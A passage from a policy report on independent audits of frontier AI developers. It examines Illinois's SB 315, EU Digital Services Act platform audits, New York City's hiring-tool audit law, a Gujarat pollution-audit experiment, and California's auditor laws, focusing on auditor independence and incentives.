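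The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) recommends that Illinois study the problem first, following Virginia, where a state department will examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license organisations to check AI systems. A study could prevent Illinois from forcing companies to buy worthless reports. But firms have little reason to train frontier AI auditors until somebody has to hire them, so a state that waits for the market to develop may wait a long time. A fixed date with more than a year's notice seems a reasonable compromise, though it would be better if the state were using that time to develop standards.

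Several of NetChoice's other arguments don't apply to the law that passed. Bos told the committee that the bill banned models posing an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and covered AI that causes children severe emotional distress. Neither provision is in the Act, and Bos left both out of the letter she sent Pritzker a week later asking him to veto the bill. She still warned him that compliance costs would hurt startups, although a company doesn't need an audit until its revenue passes $500 million. She also predicted that AI development would move to other states, but a developer that moved from Chicago to Texas would still have to comply if it offered its models in Illinois.

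The Consumer Technology Association made a better point when it complained that the bill didn't clearly address liability for modified models (CTA, 2026). Some developers publish their model weights, and other companies then adapt them. The bill's second amendment had made clear that the original developer wasn't responsible for a version that an unrelated company made. A fourth *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) removed those sentences on 21 May, the day before CTA's complaint, and the Act still doesn't clearly address liability for such models.

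Other critics thought the bill did too little. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that advocates called the bill only a first step when it passed the Senate.

### When a federal law could replace the audit

Section 17 lets developers follow a federal regime instead of the Illinois rules if the state's emergency management agency decides that the regime is close enough. The federal rules must meet three main conditions:

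- Their standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.
- They must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.
- They must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

The third condition, which requires the federal regime to include audits, is new. California and New York have similar provisions without this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Edly-Allen's first amendment also lacked it. Without the condition, developers could have avoided the audit by complying with a federal law that required only incident reports.

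A developer that wants to use Section 17 must declare this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets the federal standards. Breaking those standards also violates the Illinois Act, so the state could respond even if federal officials did nothing.

No federal regime clearly qualified in July 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in June that created a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, and Section 17 requires compulsory audits. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by two members of Congress from different parties, comes closer. It would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed and supervised auditors, according to DLA Piper. Federal licensing would also partly address the industry's complaint that nobody can tell which auditors are qualified. To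 qualify, the act would still have to meet the conditions on incident reporting and catastrophic risk.

### Could Congress cancel the audits?

Section 17 applies only when Illinois accepts a federal substitute. Congress could also pre-empt the Act by passing a law that overrides state rules on frontier AI, whether or not Illinois agrees. Such a law could ban state audit mandates without replacing them, and the conditions in Section 17 wouldn't preserve the Illinois audit requirement.

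The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, but Pritzker signed SB 315 anyway. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need Congress to act or a court to strike the law down. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes federal AI legislation as unlikely in the near term. Developers would therefore take a risk by putting off their search for an auditor in the hope that Congress will cancel the requirement before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit first, so they can find and fix problems before they have to publish a report.

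The Act's provisions are severable, so if Congress or a court removed only the audit requirement, the rest would probably survive and Illinois would have a law much like California's.

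## Audit mandates already tried on technology: large online platforms in the EU and hiring software in New York City

The first Illinois audit reports may be two years away, but two older laws already require yearly independent audits of other technology. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated hiring tools. Auditors have produced reports under the DSA, but they often declined to judge whether companies had met the most contested duties. Researchers found very few audits under the New York law.

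### How the EU audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services handle illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission had designated 28 of these services by August 2026 (Dayanc, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*, 2026). Platforms already published figures about their own conduct, but outsiders often questioned whether the figures were reliable and complete. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the calls for independent checks to those doubts.

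Under Article 37, each of these services must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give it access to all relevant data. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its obligations under the DSA and any official code of conduct it has signed. In the first round there were 178 such obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists three conclusions an auditor can reach. "Positive" means the company complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but could improve, and "negative" means it didn't comply. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific fixes and a timeframe. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires an auditor who can't judge something to explain why. The company publishes the audit report and responds in an "audit implementation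 report", where it can reject a recommendation and give its reasons. The Illinois Act doesn't require a developer to respond to its auditor.

The DSA is also stricter than Illinois about how sure the auditor must be. It requires "a reasonable level of assurance" (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), while Illinois sets no level.

The Commission's detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require auditors to analyse the evidence themselves, including evidence about algorithms, and to run tests where they still have reasonable doubts. Auditors must also decide whether the company "diligently" identified the risks its service creates for society, and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A compliance audit of the Illinois kind leaves that last question to the company, so the EU's platform audits are a trial of a more ambitious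 approach, in which a private auditor answers it.

### What the auditors concluded

The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. X hired FTI Consulting instead.

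KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the second, published in late 2025. KPMG audits some of these services, so it has an interest in how the results look.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
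| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

(The first-round totals follow from KPMG's percentages. KPMG had earlier counted 18 negative reports, probably because it included the two without an overall opinion.)

In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on single duties were negative. Evidently, failing a few duties was enough for a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is therefore almost useless for comparing companies, and a reader has to read the conclusions on each duty.

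Auditors found most fault with concrete duties. Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of second-round conclusions on this duty were negative. For the duty to reduce risks to society, 9% of conclusions were negative, 30% were positive and 43% were positive with comments. In the remaining 17% of cases, the auditor reached no conclusion.

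The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may reflect real improvement, but it is weak evidence of it. The three percentages in each round add up to 100, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors withheld a conclusion. The second round also included four new services.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the third-round reports published by 1 December 2026, when some companies had yet to publish theirs. Many auditors again declined to judge whether platforms had met duties that a regulator was investigating. KPMG did so for TikTok's protection of minors and its tools for reporting illegal content, among other matters. FTI was more direct about its clients' failings. It found for the second year running that Pornhub failed to protect minors. It also said that AliExpress, which had rated its own fraud risk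 "very low", hadn't shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods worked well enough.

### X's auditors and the Commission's fine

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, after finding three breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*; European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X sold a blue "verified" checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account. Its public ad archive was unreliable and not transparent enough, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission had been investigating these matters since 2023.

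X's second audit report, this time by BDO, another large accounting firm, had come out days earlier. According to Albert, BDO issued no conclusion where the Commission was investigating, and KPMG counted no negative conclusions on any single duty. Readers could learn from the report that the Commission was investigating X, which was already public, but not whether X had broken the rules.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY faced a similar situation at Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion.

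FTI, which did X's first audit, was stricter. It judged X's handling of risks to society even though the Commission was also investigating that, and it was the only first-round auditor to reach a negative conclusion there. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people, and FTI objected that X treated this purely as a safeguard when it might also create risks. Albert doesn't report what FTI concluded about checkmarks, advertisements or researchers' access, so we can't tell from his account whether FTI anticipated the fine.

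X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO. The switch alone proves little, because the DSA allows a company to change auditors and some other EU audit rules periodically require it. But BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms. The group advises auditors that in many cases they should withhold conclusions on duties under investigation, so X could have predicted that BDO would say less than FTI.

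BDO took no position on the three breaches. The Commission had to establish them itself, which took two years. When it imposed the fine, it still hadn't decided whether X had mishandled risks to society, so it had neither confirmed nor refuted FTI's negative conclusions. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

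### The criticisms, and what auditors say in reply

The audits are easiest to criticize for the conclusions they withheld. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook and six on which KPMG gave none for TikTok. EY said the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. Deloitte gave much the same reason in 2026 for leaving out seven matters in its audit of the online shop Shein. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

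Holznagel answers that nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. The auditors have a slightly better case than he allows, since the article provides for cases where an auditor is "unable" to reach an opinion. They can also argue that reasonable assurance commits them to a positive statement, which they shouldn't make if they know that important evidence is missing. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, and FTI managed to reach conclusions at X. Investigations can also last for years. By KPMG's count, the Commission had opened 15 and finished three by January 2026. If auditors stay silent throughout an investigation, the public loses an independent view of the duties that matter most.

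A second criticism is that companies define the standard they have to meet. The DSA uses ambiguous terms such as "timely" and "frequently". In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give "opinions of legal interpretation" and left Meta to define such terms. Meta decided that "timely" handling of a complaint on Facebook meant 72 hours. It also decided that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year, and set the penalty at a 24-hour block. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient, but he found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

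This division of labour is familiar from financial auditing, where managers prepare the accounts and the auditor checks them. But detailed accounting standards limit managers' choices, and the DSA has no equivalent for most of its vaguer duties. An auditor can still supply its own benchmark, as FTI did when it used readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language. Holznagel accepts that audits might become more subjective if more auditors did this, but he sees this as an advantage because competing readings of the law can help people agree on what it requires.

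The missing benchmarks particularly weakened the audits of risk assessments. A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. According to Albert, auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules about when to do such an assessment. They didn't say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

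Holznagel also criticises how little the auditors tested. EY "inspected a submission" to check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, but did not say how many kinds of report or user it tried. Evaluators of an earlier German law had sent platforms real notices to see how they responded. Nobody appears to have done that on a large scale for the DSA audits, so readers mostly depend on the company's own records and explanations.

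In its YouTube report, EY declined to give an opinion or "any form of assurance" about how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases, but that is a reason to examine them. Holznagel reads EY's statement as a "white flag". EY did inspect some code and documentation, however, and the Delegated Regulation requires tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts.

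The reports have still given outsiders new information, such as Meta's seven-violation rule, which nobody outside the company knew about before the audits and which critics can now dispute.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began applying it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

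The auditor mainly calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The law requires employers to have a tool audited and the audit published before they use it, but it does not require a good ratio. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio might still break other laws against discrimination.

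For Wright's study, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may never have used such a tool, and others may have stopped, since Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers retreating from them. Others may have used a tool and decided that the law didn't apply to it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because in every case the employer's website has no audit on it.

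#### How employers could decide that the law didn't apply

The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools. The final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace a human decision, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls their discretion "unfettered".

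Suppose a company's software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. The company could decide that the software doesn't "substantially" assist because the recruiter makes the real decision, and so hire no auditor and publish nothing. Enforcement of the law depended on complaints, which was a serious weakness because the other 950 applicants don't know that software ranked them and are unlikely to complain. The penalties were also small, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

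Many employers, even those willing to comply, don't record applicants' race and gender, so an auditor can't calculate the ratio from the employer's own data.

#### The state's review, and what has changed

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the report reposted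 by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper warned employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. It would take another survey like Wright's to find out whether more employers now publish audits.

### What carries over to frontier AI

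New York's main problem probably won't recur in Illinois, where the duty to have an audit depends on a developer's computing power and revenue. The few companies that pass both thresholds are well known, so the Attorney General would notice if one of them published no audit report. The EU's Code of Practice does give companies discretion similar to New York's. A company makes the first judgement about whether its new model is "similarly safe or safer", and can skip outside testing if it decides that it is.

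The DSA also makes the shortage of auditors look less serious. Nobody had done a DSA audit before 2024, yet all 19 services found a firm to do one. This suggests that a legal duty can create a supply of auditors fairly quickly, contrary to what NetChoice told Illinois legislators. But the new auditors may not have the right skills. The firms that audited the platforms mostly declined to give an opinion on algorithms, and a frontier model is harder to examine than a recommender system.

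The EU auditors did best with the kind of evidence that an Illinois auditor would use. They noticed late notifications and missing documents, so they would probably have noticed Alder's late nerve-agent test as well. They would have been less likely to question Birch's limit of 95. The DSA explicitly told auditors to decide whether safeguards were effective, but most of them still examined only the company's procedures. Adding a similar instruction to the Illinois Act might therefore change little unless somebody also published benchmarks. The Commission published such benchmarks for child safety in its July 2025 guidelines, and most platforms now compare their own measures with them.

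A company's own risk assessment can also lead an auditor to overlook a new danger. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got the Grok chatbot to undress real people in photographs and produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Scott and Jahangir report that X's 2026 risk assessment discusses AI-generated intimate images mostly as material made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only whether X had followed its own procedure could miss the problem. Frontier developers also write the documents that define their audits, and their models gain new abilities faster than most platforms add features.

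Auditors of frontier AI could also withhold conclusions. California is already suing OpenAI, and an auditor in 2028 might argue that it can't reach a conclusion because a state's lawyers hold evidence it hasn't seen. Illinois could prevent this by stating in advance that an investigation doesn't justify withholding a conclusion.

The EU could strengthen its Code of Practice for AI models by borrowing a rule from the DSA. Signing a DSA code of conduct is voluntary, but a platform that signs one must let its auditor check whether it kept its commitments. The AI Code has no such requirement. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that seven platforms signed the DSA code on hate speech and five of them included the results of that check in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok hadn't yet included them, and X didn't report on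 each commitment.

OpenAI will soon need a DSA auditor, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The additional duties apply from the end of December. The auditor will examine how OpenAI deals with matters such as illegal content, harm to minors and interference in elections. It won't have to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework before releasing the model that ChatGPT runs on.

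## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and California's new laws

X could replace the auditor that had criticised it because the DSA, like the Illinois Act, lets the audited company choose its auditor. The company also pays the auditor. An auditor therefore has a reason to overlook problems, since leniency can help it keep clients and a reputation for leniency can attract new ones. It can be lenient without lying, by testing fewer items, accepting a weak explanation or deciding that a breach isn't material.

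Credit rating agencies face the same conflict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Such comparisons suggest a problem but can't show what would happen if the arrangement changed. Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

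### The ordinary audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

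The prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them.

### What the researchers changed

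The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that were eligible for these private audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. For the treatment plants, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
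- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether plants would have accepted a levy to pay for it.

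Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of the ordinary plants. The auditors there didn't know this could happen, so the researchers could measure how honestly they reported under the old system.

### False reports and pollution

The problem was clearest in the readings for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the engineers rechecked, they found 59% of readings over the limit and only 19% in that narrow band. The auditors had evidently been inventing readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

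Across all pollutants, auditors at the ordinary plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors at treatment plants put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Pollution in the treatment group was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the groups also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

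The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants, so the worst polluters had good reason to fear an honest report. An Illinois developer would have less to fear, because the penalties are small next to its revenue and the auditor can't stop a release.

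### Which change made the difference?

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central pool and the rechecks each contributed.

Several audit firms worked at both treatment plants and ordinary plants in the same year, and they reported violations more often at the treatment plants. The results therefore don't depend on better auditors joining the treatment. Extra income alone doesn't explain the difference either, because it would have made the firms more careful at both kinds of plant.

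The evidence about two of the changes is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after the engineers had rechecked one of their clients among those plants, presumably because they realised they could be rechecked again.

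The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have stopped auditors from inventing readings. The researchers estimated that taking real readings would cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, but the treatment paid only about $420 more on average. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have kept inventing readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with rechecks. Without rechecks of the readings, a plant could secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor. The experiment didn't test this argument, but it is plausible and is a reason to expect less from a law that adopts only one of the changes.

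### From chimneys to safety frameworks

A plant's chimney emissions are easy to recheck because a second engineer can use the same method at the same spot, and neither the plant nor the auditor chose the numerical limit. Parts of a frontier AI audit are as easy to recheck, and perhaps easier. Smoke changes from day to day, but a developer's logs still show years later when it ran a test and what score it recorded. If the auditor of Alder, one of the two invented Illinois developers, left the late nerve-agent test out of its report, a second auditor with the same logs would probably notice.

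Judgements are harder to recheck than measurements. If one auditor decides that Birch's head of safety has enough authority and another disagrees, neither opinion is a correct reading against which to check the other. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for agreeing with whoever rechecks them, which might discourage the most perceptive ones.

Random assignment may also work less well in a small market. In Gujarat, the researchers could spread hundreds of plants among dozens of audit firms. Illinois may have only a handful of developers to audit, and a random draw could send a team with no biologist to the company whose models pose the greatest biological risk. A state could instead draw at random from a shortlist of firms that had shown they had the right skills. Even then, an auditor might go easy on a developer in the hope of winning other work from it.

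Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Still, the experiment shows that false reporting can be widespread even when auditors need formal qualifications, face limits on repeat business and can be decertified. Legislators have mostly chosen safeguards of this kind for AI auditors.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 will let the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405 will make certain auditors register. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

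#### SB 813: recognised experts

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status called "independent verification organization". The state's Government Operations Agency will give it to auditors that show they can assess an AI model's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no deadline for the agency to recognise the first organisation.

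Organisations applying for recognition propose their own benchmarks and methods, so a recognised organisation could tell Birch that its limit of 95 correct answers is dangerous, which the Illinois auditor can't do. But Birch would have to hire it first, and the law explicitly leaves that decision to the company. The organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require the report to include the organisation's findings about any company.

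A recognised organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The organisation must not depend on the company operationally or let the company control its conclusions. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

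The enacted law is much weaker than the early version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In that version, the Attorney General would have appointed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill. The defence would have made the conflict of interest worse, because a developer would have been paying for legal protection as well as an opinion. Legislators removed the defence, and under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case.

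A later version, from June 2026, would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and another for going well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every use of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law has no commission and doesn't direct the state to write its own safety standards. It keeps the 2025 idea that the state should identify private bodies competent to judge AI risk. Senator McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

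#### AB 1405: registered auditors

AB 1405 is stricter, but its duties fall on auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. A team that only tests a model's capabilities at the developer's request would probably not have to register. It is less clear whether audits required by Illinois law count, because AB 1405 exempts audits that another statute required before AB 1405's rules took effect.

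To register in California, an auditor must give the state its name, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures, and pay a fee. It must use competent staff, but it doesn't have to pass an exam or show the agency a past audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates these requirements when it describes the two Californian laws together as creating a licensing process.

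AB 1405's rules on the audit report are more useful. The auditor must tell the company what it examined, what it found and how the company could fix any deficiencies. The auditor must also list anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any important gaps in its evidence or access. Under these rules, the DSA auditors who declined to judge algorithms would have had to report such gaps. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

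A registered auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company being audited in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Staff working on an audit may not look for a job with the company while the audit is under way.

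Auditors can take a job at a company the day after they finish auditing it. Earlier versions of the California bill made them wait 12 months. Legislators dropped that rule and moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, but they kept the public register, the channel for reporting misconduct, and the protection for auditors' employees who report their own firm.

Licensed accountants don't have to follow most of these rules directly. The law treats them as meeting the requirements on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This exemption may cover much of the market, since accounting firms did most of the DSA audits.

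The state can remove other auditors from the register, but AB 1405 provides for an investigation only after a complaint. New York City's hiring law had the same weakness. A company that has received a lenient report is unlikely to complain about it, so the agency would depend largely on complaints from the auditor's own staff.

### Who could audit a frontier developer today

Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law requires an audit but describes "a profession that does not exist". In California, industry groups called the current supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They meant that there are no common procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. Even Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, estimated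 in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, could qualify to certify AI models. Fathom therefore had a commercial reason to support the bill.

All of this is true of a profession like accountancy, with exams, shared standards and a body that can bar people from practising. There may still be people who could do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation lacking some of the skills could subcontract or form a consortium, which the Illinois Act seems to allow.

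Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but competition among them had driven the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. The state had required audits since 1996, and more firms volunteered for the experiment than the researchers could use. If Illinois attracts plenty of auditors by 2028, that will answer the industry's objection, but it won't show that the audits are good.

### Accreditation, supervision and pooled fees

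Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm could qualify to audit cybersecurity, for example, without claiming expertise in pathogens. Virginia is studying the question and may go further by requiring a licence. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Accreditation tests an auditor before it starts work, so somebody also has to check the audits it produces. Brundage and colleagues want this done by a non-profit supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002. The PCAOB decides who may audit companies listed on US stock markets, investigates auditors and fines them. The new body would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

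The 2002 reform left listed companies paying their own auditors. It also didn't require them to change auditors regularly, as three former heads of the US securities regulator had recommended. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. For frontier AI, a supervisor would be most useful if it redid a random sample of each auditor's checks without warning, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

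The Transparency Coalition has more faith that concern for their reputation will keep auditors honest. It notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk of such a collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving them.

Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, but AB 1405 includes one only for people who leave the company to become auditors. A wait for auditors who want to join the company is arguably more important, because an auditor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. But a long wait would discourage some experts from auditing, and few people can currently do it.

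None of the current rules comes close to the Gujarat package:

| Rules | Who chooses the auditor | Money | Moving between jobs | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | Fixed fee from a pool, later with accuracy bonuses | Not part of the experiment | Engineers recheck 20% of readings |
| California, AB 1405 | The company | Reasonable pay allowed, but no interest that would impair independence | 12-month wait before auditing a former employer on the same subject | The state after a complaint, or the accountancy board for accountants |
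| Illinois | The company | No financial interest in each other, and pay can't depend on results | The report must disclose conflicts of interest | No dedicated supervisor |
| EU Code of Practice, for evaluators | The company | No financial dependence on the company | No management or operational dependence on it | The AI Office can question the company's choice |
| EU AI Act, for the Commission's experts | The Commission | Commission considers contracts with developers in at least the past 12 months | Commission considers shared managers and staff | The Commission |

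Outside the Gujarat experiment, the Commission's experts are the only reviewers in the table whom the developer doesn't choose, but they work only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model.

According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework asked governments to fund evaluators directly or arrange a pool, so that no evaluator would depend on any one developer for money. Brundage and colleagues also say that alternatives to payment by the audited company should be explored urgently.

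Paying auditors from a pool would make their income depend less on satisfying any one client. But if each developer could still choose its auditor, lenient firms would attract the most work, even with the pool paying. The developers also shouldn't run the pool, because so few companies would pay into it that they could agree among themselves to favor undemanding auditors.

Under the Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill, a federal centre would license auditors, set their conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and discipline those that broke the rules. But each developer would have to hire an auditor twice a year and would still choose which licensed firm to use.

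## Outside reviews that frontier developers have accepted without a legal duty

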